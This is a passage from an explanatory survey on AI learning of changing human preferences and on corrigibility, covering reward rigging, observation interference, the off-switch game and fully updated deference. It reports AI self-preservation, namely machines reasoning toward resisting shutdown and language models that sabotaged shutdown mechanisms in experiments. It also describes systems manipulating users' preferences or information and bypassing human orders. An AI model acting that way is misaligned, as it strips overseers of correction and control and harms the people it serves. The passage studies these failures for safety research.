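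Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who would rate his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 but, once he believed them, would rate each later exposure at +100. In problems like this one, the outcome of each action is certain and one action changes the person irreversibly. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the best long-run average satisfaction is higher after the change than without it, every plan that maximises satisfaction over a long enough period will change the person.

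Planning over shorter periods removes this incentive but can create others. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases a user today but makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

### Asking about heroin, or giving it

A contributor to an online forum described a more extreme case. An assistant can either ask somebody whether they want heroin, or administer it and observe the reaction. Its designers want it to ask, so they make sure that every reward function it could learn scores asking above giving. If the assistant gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function that scores giving at 5 and asking at 7. In this example, the person would refuse if asked, and the assistant would then learn a function that scores giving at −1 and asking at 1. Asking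 is better under both functions. But the assistant scores each action with the function it would learn by taking that action, so it gets 5 for giving the drug and only 1 for asking, and it gives the drug.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls such a learning process "riggable", meaning that the reward function the machine expects to learn, averaged over the possible observations, depends on how the machine acts. A rigging machine can expect its belief to move in a particular direction, which the pricing example showed an honest Bayesian can't do. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates the difference with a coin. Somebody who will see a coin in an hour can start at 50% for heads and update on what they see. If they may also turn the coin over, they can make sure they see heads, but under the same update rule the result still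 counts as something they discovered.

A stronger requirement is that the process be "uninfluenceable", which means that the machine's observations only help it work out facts that already determine the right reward function:

P(R | history) = the sum over possible worlds of P(R | world) × P(world | history)

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that gives the same reward function on average after every history. They also prove that a machine with an unriggable process never chooses a plan that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces a machine that chooses such a plan, as the assistant with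 the heroin does.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss assigns a chess program to White or Black and gives it the goal of making that side win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that it will have to make its opponent win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the program will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

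Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small simulated world where an agent can ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker gets a reward of 10 for collecting money, a doctor gets 1 for collecting a stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and averages the two reward functions if it asks neither. A "counterfactual" agent pursues the career its mother would name if it went straight to her, whether or not it does.

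| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (agent knows) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (agent knows) | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

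In the second row, the standard agent avoids a question because it knows the answer and would score lower after hearing it. The counterfactual agent's better scores depend partly on the researchers' decision to count the mother's answer as correct. With a real person, the designer would have to specify what that person would have said without the machine's interference, and the machine would have to estimate it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

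Treating preferences as fixed facts doesn't guarantee safety either, because the machine still needs a rule for inferring them from behaviour. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* calls such rules bridging assumptions. In another version of the heroin example, the assistant assumes that people always act on their true preferences. At first it is at least 90% sure that people dislike heroin, so it leaves them alone. It then learns exactly how people behave: they mildly avoid heroin if they have never had it, and desperately seek it once somebody has forced it on them. The only fixed preference that fits both behaviours is a mild dislike of heroin if it isn't forced on them and a strong liking for it if it is. Under that preference, forcing heroin on someone is worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1, so the assistant forces it on them.

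Learning more about people's behaviour made this assistant worse. More observation wouldn't help, because people would behave the same way if the drug were overriding what they want.

### Changing what a person sees

A machine can also influence an answer by controlling what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistants that share the person's goal completely but may hide or alter information. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give the person more information.

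In one example, a user picks one of two computers in a cluster for a job. Both are built around ordinary processors (CPUs) from different manufacturers. The user cares slightly about the manufacturer and a great deal about whether a computer has graphics chips (GPUs), but the assistant doesn't know whether the user wants GPUs. Because it will later schedule jobs for the user, it makes one of the computers look like a GPU machine and observes the choice.

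Suppose the right manufacturer is worth 1 to the user and the right kind of computer is worth 10. If the false description hides the manufacturers, the user misses the better one half the time, an expected loss of 0.5. Learning which kind the user wants is worth an expected 5 on each later job where the assistant would otherwise have to guess. This is probing, and the user benefits overall in expectation, but the assistant gets its evidence by showing them a choice that doesn't exist.

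Emmons and colleagues prove that in some assistance games every optimal pair of strategies requires either this kind of interference or a person who gives up immediate reward to send a signal. Here, the user could choose the first CPU machine to mean "I prefer GPUs", but only if the user and the assistant had agreed on that code. They also prove that neither is needed if the person and the assistant can freely exchange unlimited messages. In this example, the assistant could just ask "GPU or CPU?" They expect interference to remain relevant because communication takes effort and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

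In their simulation, an assistant hides products for a different reason, to steer a person away from poor ones. When the assistant had no private information, it did best by hiding nothing, and it gained more from hiding products the more private information it had. No experiment has measured how often an assistant would interfere to learn a preference. Their model also keeps θ fixed, but given the evidence on framing, a false menu could change the preference as well as reveal it.

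### Whose preferences should count

If preferences change, "do what the person wants" is incomplete until somebody says when. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and four of them give different verdicts on the listener's month of music:

| Judge every day by the listener's taste | 30 days of varied music | 30 days of hits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On that day | 180 | 235 | Hits |
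| At the end of the month | 180 | 240 | Hits |
| At the start | 180 | 90 | Varied |
| As it would have been without the recommender (here, still varied) | 180 | 90 | Varied |

Carroll and colleagues associate the first objective with recommenders that maximise engagement over time. The second resembles training a chat assistant on people's ratings of finished answers, and may help explain sycophancy such as the GPT-4o update's. The second objective gives the machine even more freedom to influence people, because their initial preferences don't count.

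Judging by initial preferences protects the listener here, but it can also trap people. If the listener had started with narrow taste and later grown out of it, this recommender would try to change them back. Acting on an initial preference can also make the person lose it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that judged by his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

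Using the preferences a person would have had without the machine allows for natural growth, but it gives the machine no credit for helping them grow further, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A designer could instead treat one set of preferences as authoritative, such as those the person would endorse on reflection. Somebody then has to decide what counts as proper reflection, and serving those preferences can still change the person, as it changed the poet.

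The remaining objectives limit influence more directly. One is based only on the present moment, which would give the listener varied music but fails with clickbait. Another allows only plans under which preferences change exactly as they would have without the machine. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only plan it allows is to do nothing.

The paper proposes ParetoUD, which permits a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. Suppose that if the system does nothing, the listener will turn on a radio worth 5 a day to either taste, or 150 over the month. A month with nine days of hits is worth 153 to the varied taste and 156 to the narrow one, so it passes. If the radio is worth 5.5 a day, no mixture passes, because a plan that matches the radio can have at most five days of hits for the varied taste but needs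 at least twelve for the narrow one.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are good. The listener's table could equally describe a music teacher, with scales in place of hits and a pupil who comes to love practising. Asking for consent beforehand helps only partly, because what the pupil wants may change between agreeing to the lessons and judging them.

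### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that machines will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model describes a person by a set of preferences in several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, together with beliefs about the world. The machine tries to improve the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

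- It should not set the layers against each other, for example by feeding an urge that undermines a long-term commitment.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back at the end.
- It should not move preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not add to the factual errors on which preferences rest.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

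The third constraint compares the person's preferences under the machine's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention:

sum over t of d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B

Here d is a measure of distance and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit caps the distance at each step.

This formula misses some large changes because it compares average preferences. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to move someone's politics far to the left or the same distance to the right. The average doesn't change, so the measured influence is zero, even though the person's politics are certain to change. Averaging the distances instead of the preferences would detect this change.

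The second constraint has a different weakness because a machine that changes somebody's taste can also produce the later endorsement. The listener with narrow taste would look back on a month of hits with approval. The limit on influence is therefore essential, and it depends on the baseline it uses. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where the existing course is harmful. For education, they suggest comparing with a human tutor.

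The paper leaves the distance measure, the tolerances and the division into layers to later work, and does not test the framework. The machine would also have to infer the person's preferences and beliefs from behaviour and forecast how its own actions would change them.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Sometimes people change what they ask for because they have discovered what they like. Someone who has heard little jazz may start requesting it after a few good tracks, although they could have enjoyed it all along. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this case. In each round, a person suggests one of several options, and a robot decides which one to use. The person then experiences the reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

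If the person already knows what they like and makes only random mistakes, the robot can choose the option they have suggested most often, and its expected total loss stays finite. The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. A greedy learner may settle early on a mediocre option, and a robot that follows the majority of their suggestions will keep them on that option, so learning remains incomplete for both the person and the robot.

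The robot can prevent it by occasionally trying every option, less and less often. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far, the pair's average loss per round then falls to zero.

They also found that a worse learner can be easier to help. One simulated person repeated any option that had just given a reward and switched after any failure. This strategy is poor on its own because it abandons even good options after a single failure. But the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last option worked, so in principle it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. With four options and 50 rounds, the pair earned an average of 3.5 fewer rewards than they would have by always using the best option, while the best unassisted learner earned 3.2 fewer.

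The robot raised this person's total reward by 3.75 when it correctly modelled them as still learning what they liked, but lowered it by 1.97 when it assumed they already knew. That mistaken assumption did harm with four of the five simulated learning strategies. Chan and colleagues did not test real people, whose strategies may match none of the five.

In a version where the robot could either act or let the person choose, it learned to first try the options evenly so that the person could experience them, then watch what they chose, and finally use the apparent favourite. A music recommender could do the same, and sampling genres evenly at the start would at least avoid favouring the ones that most easily please people.

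The bandit model assumes that the reward of each option is fixed, so it treats every change in the person's suggestions as a discovery about those rewards. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the same change could mean that the machine has changed what the person wants. If a listener asks for hits after a month of hearing them, the record would be the same whether the listener discovered a taste for hits or the recommender created it. A recommender that has only the requests to go on must rely on its designer's assumption about which happened.

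## Whether a machine that has finished learning still defers

Researchers often argue that a machine would accept correction because it is uncertain what a person wants, so an order to stop gives it useful information. But probing removes that uncertainty, and may also remove the machine's reason to accept correction. For example, a recommender that is sure a listener has discovered a taste for hits has little reason to take the listener's complaint seriously.

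### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person, and a person who never errs allows the action only when U is positive. Therefore

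value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0) = the best the robot can do alone

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting and switching off both have an expected value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 5, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Deferring helps only because the person's choice depends on the action's value. If lightning were as likely to switch off the robot before a good action as before a bad one, waiting for it would gain nothing.

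Now let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and ε the probability that the person makes a mistake, either by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one. Then

value of acting = 10(2p − 1)

value of deferring = 10(p − ε)

When p is at least one half, deferring beats acting only if ε is less than 1 − p, which means the person must be less likely to err than the robot.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
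|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 99% confidence, asking even a person who never errs adds only 0.1, so a robot that counted an interruption as a loss of 0.2 would not ask. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a machine with no uncertainty never defers when consulting a person carries a penalty, however rational the person is.

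Learning can quickly reduce the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 5, and the person never errs. Deferring adds 1.98 when the standard deviation is 10, 0.42 when it is 5, and 0.02 when it is 2.5. Questions that halve the standard deviation twice without moving the mean remove about 99% of the incentive.

A certainty-equivalent machine, which treats its best estimate as certain, acts from the start as if it had finished learning. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a machine learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A version that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while three versions that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

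### The case for deferring less

Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and his colleagues reasonably reply that a machine that shares a person's goal should defer less when it does know better. For example, an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In the table, a robot that is rightly 99% sure gives an error-prone person 9.8 by acting and 8.9 by deferring.

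*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) reports a theorem by Milli and colleagues that generalizes this. If the machine's belief correctly reflects its evidence, its departures from a person's orders do not make that person worse off on average. Making the machine artificially unsure would keep it deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

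A machine may also have good reason to bypass a person who never errs, if each of them knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

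| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The best plan, which averages 1.75, is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The user can then block the one disastrous combination without also blocking legacy code that would have worked.

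Giving the person more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks a poorly informed user, but it stops asking about one type of code when the user knows the exact version. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send a few more messages can make it defer less. But if it can tell the user everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best plans.

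In these examples, the user benefits from the assistant's independence because the assistant's goal and beliefs are assumed to be correct. A user who saw only that the assistant had run code without permission couldn't tell whether it was right or confidently wrong.

### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection, made in *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that instead of letting people switch it off, an uncertain machine would do better to stay on, learn what they want by watching them, and then pursue that goal itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group at Berkeley.

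Suppose a powerful machine thinks people have one of three goals, all equally likely. If people switch it off, they pursue their goal themselves and achieve 6 out of a possible 10. Picking a goal now would get the machine 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or 3.3 on average. With only these options, it would accept shutdown. But if it expects to learn the goal first and still achieve 9 after the delay, it will resist shutdown even while it is uncertain.

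Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which exists because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. In the example with +10 and −10, deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 4. If the robot could instead disable the switch, study other evidence and judge correctly 95% of the time, it would get 4.5.

If a designer made the uncertainty impossible to resolve, the machine could learn nothing about the goal from the person's behaviour, including pressing the switch, so it would have no reason to defer. It would plan for the average of the possible goals, as the robot facing unlabelled lava would have done without its worst-case rule.

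Whether resisting shutdown is bad for people depends on what the machine ends up believing. If the true goal is one of the three and the machine identifies it, resisting gets people 9 instead of 6. *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that a prior which reliably led to people's true values would largely solve the problem, but argues that nobody knows how to write one. So the dispute is mostly about what happens when the machine's model is wrong.

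### When the true preference is outside the model

Carey shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. In the example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

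The faulty machine always takes the risky action, because that action looks better to it whatever θ is. In 5% of cases the error coincides with a θ of 1, and the person loses 50. Even with the best possible instructions, the expected result is about −1. Adding an off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help, because the order to stop is evidence only about θ, and the mistake is in the formula.

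Dual control makes this kind of error worse. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses exclude the truth usually still becomes confident in whichever hypothesis fits the data best. The walking assistant's variance shrinks by the same amount however the person responds, so the assistant becomes confident just as fast when its model is wrong, and stronger pushes make it confident sooner. More informative data would fix incomplete learning, but here it only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

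Suppose the taxi, which assumes every passenger wants either a smooth ride or an early arrival, picks up a passenger who cares only about the view. The smooth road has the better view in 12 of 20 questions. If the taxi starts out 50% confident that the passenger wants a smooth ride, the mild questions from earlier raise its confidence to 98%. The stark questions, which it treats as more informative, raise it above 99.999%. By the rule in the off-switch game, the taxi should then ignore any passenger whose error rate is above 0.001%.

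Having the taxi also estimate the passenger's consistency wouldn't solve this. The taxi would be only about 84% sure, but it would also conclude that the passenger answers wrongly 40% of the time. That is higher than the taxi's own 16% chance of error, so it still wouldn't defer.

The taxi could detect when its model predicts the answers badly. Milli and colleagues proposed such a check, in which a machine obeys orders for a trial period and then defers permanently if it hasn't predicted them well. Carey describes a machine that passes this check even though it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It predicts every order perfectly because both actions look the same to it, and after the trial period it does the wrong thing indefinitely.

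More capable models don't necessarily avoid false confidence. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how language models settle on an interpretation of a user's task during a conversation. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the share of confidently wrong interpretations was 4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 17.9% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model was also more often confidently right. A user who had to correct the larger model would more often face an assistant that was sure of a mistaken interpretation.

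### Giving the machine more possibilities

An obvious remedy is a prior broad enough to include the person's true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a very large set of possible goals is no longer an obstacle in itself. Their Minecraft assistant predicts a probability for each type of block at each location, so it can represent houses it has never seen. Participants in their study rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

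But every possible house is an arrangement of ten block types on a grid, and nobody has a comparable list of parts for human preferences. Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will need shortcuts, any of which could contain a mistake. For example, the Minecraft researchers tried to make training easier by rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting.

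Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a milder mismatch in their assistance game for language models by giving the assistant a model of the user that differed from the simulated user it met. The assistant still chose useful questions. Neither experiment tested whether a confident assistant would let somebody switch it off, so they provide evidence that assistance games can produce helpful machines, but not that those machines stay correctable.

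Changing how the machine interprets a correction may help more than making it less sure of what the person wants. In the block-building task, a robot that treats each human move as a deliberate signal can switch to the right shape after one move, even if it began 99% sure of the wrong one, as long as the right shape is among those it considers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove this for games in which every goal has its own signal, signalling carries no penalty and the person is almost perfectly rational.

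### Incomplete and drifting preferences

People may also look error-prone because the machine asks them to compare things they can't rank. Suppose holiday A is better than holiday B by 3 on comfort and worse by 2 on price. A person means to weigh the two equally, but the weight varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1. By Benavoli and colleagues' formula, they pick A 84% of the time and B 16%. If A were better on both counts, they would pick it almost every time. A machine that treats the 16% as mistakes will stop deferring once it is more than 84% sure that A is better.

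Benavoli and colleagues therefore want machines to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to learn several utilities instead of one. They prove that no other choice then dominates deferring to a rational person. This doesn't make deferring the best choice, since the options may be incomparable for the machine too. Allowing incomplete preferences removes one bad reason for ignoring people, but if the person really does make mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty, deferring is still always worse.

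Drifting preferences would stop a machine from becoming certain. If the walking assistant pushes with a strength of 1 and drift adds 0.05 to the variance every day, the variance after each response levels off at 0.2 instead of shrinking to zero. The machine therefore keeps some reason to defer, but mainly in close cases. In the normal-distribution example, deferring was worth almost nothing once the mean was two standard deviations above zero. The machine can also respond to drift by running another test instead of deferring. If it causes the drift itself, it may shift preferences towards approving of what it does.

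### Correction as a fixed rule

A designer can instead require the machine to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes. In Carey's example, the person first orders the safe action. A working machine obeys, for a value of 1. A faulty one takes the risky action, and the person then orders it to shut down before any harm occurs, for a value of 0. The expected value is 0.9, compared with about −1 without the rule. Carey suggests putting such a rule in a small module that engineers can verify separately.

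The module works only if the machine doesn't bypass it. When Carey lets the faulty machine bypass the point where the person can stop it, the losses return. A large reward for shutdown makes even a working machine switch itself off. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly increases it.

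Benavoli and colleagues explain why a finite reward for obedience can fail. If obeying a shutdown order earns 10 and each unfinished task is worth 3, the machine obeys with three tasks left, but with four it can earn 12 by ignoring the order. They propose ranking obedience above the tasks, so that the machine considers tasks only when choosing among options that comply equally well with the order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks safety goals above the task, after proving that no single reward can meet all the standard criteria for correctability in every problem of the kind it studies. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts updates to it. Unlike the off-switch game, this approach does not assume that the machine already wants what the person wants.

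Telling a language model to accept shutdown doesn't create a rule of this kind. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over other instructions.

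A fixed rule also has a drawback, because the machine must obey even when its own choice is better. For the robot that is 99% sure and a person who errs 10% of the time, obeying lowers the expected value of each decision by 0.9 if the robot's model is right. If the model is wrong and the action is certain to be worth −10, deferring reduces the expected loss from 10 to 1, so the rule is worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is above 9%. If a bad action is worth −100, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The designer has to estimate this chance without relying on the robot's 99%, which already assumes that its model is right.

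The designer must also decide whose orders count. A car that obeyed every order to stop could leave the toddler stranded by the road, so it might accept such orders only from a parent or a remote operator.
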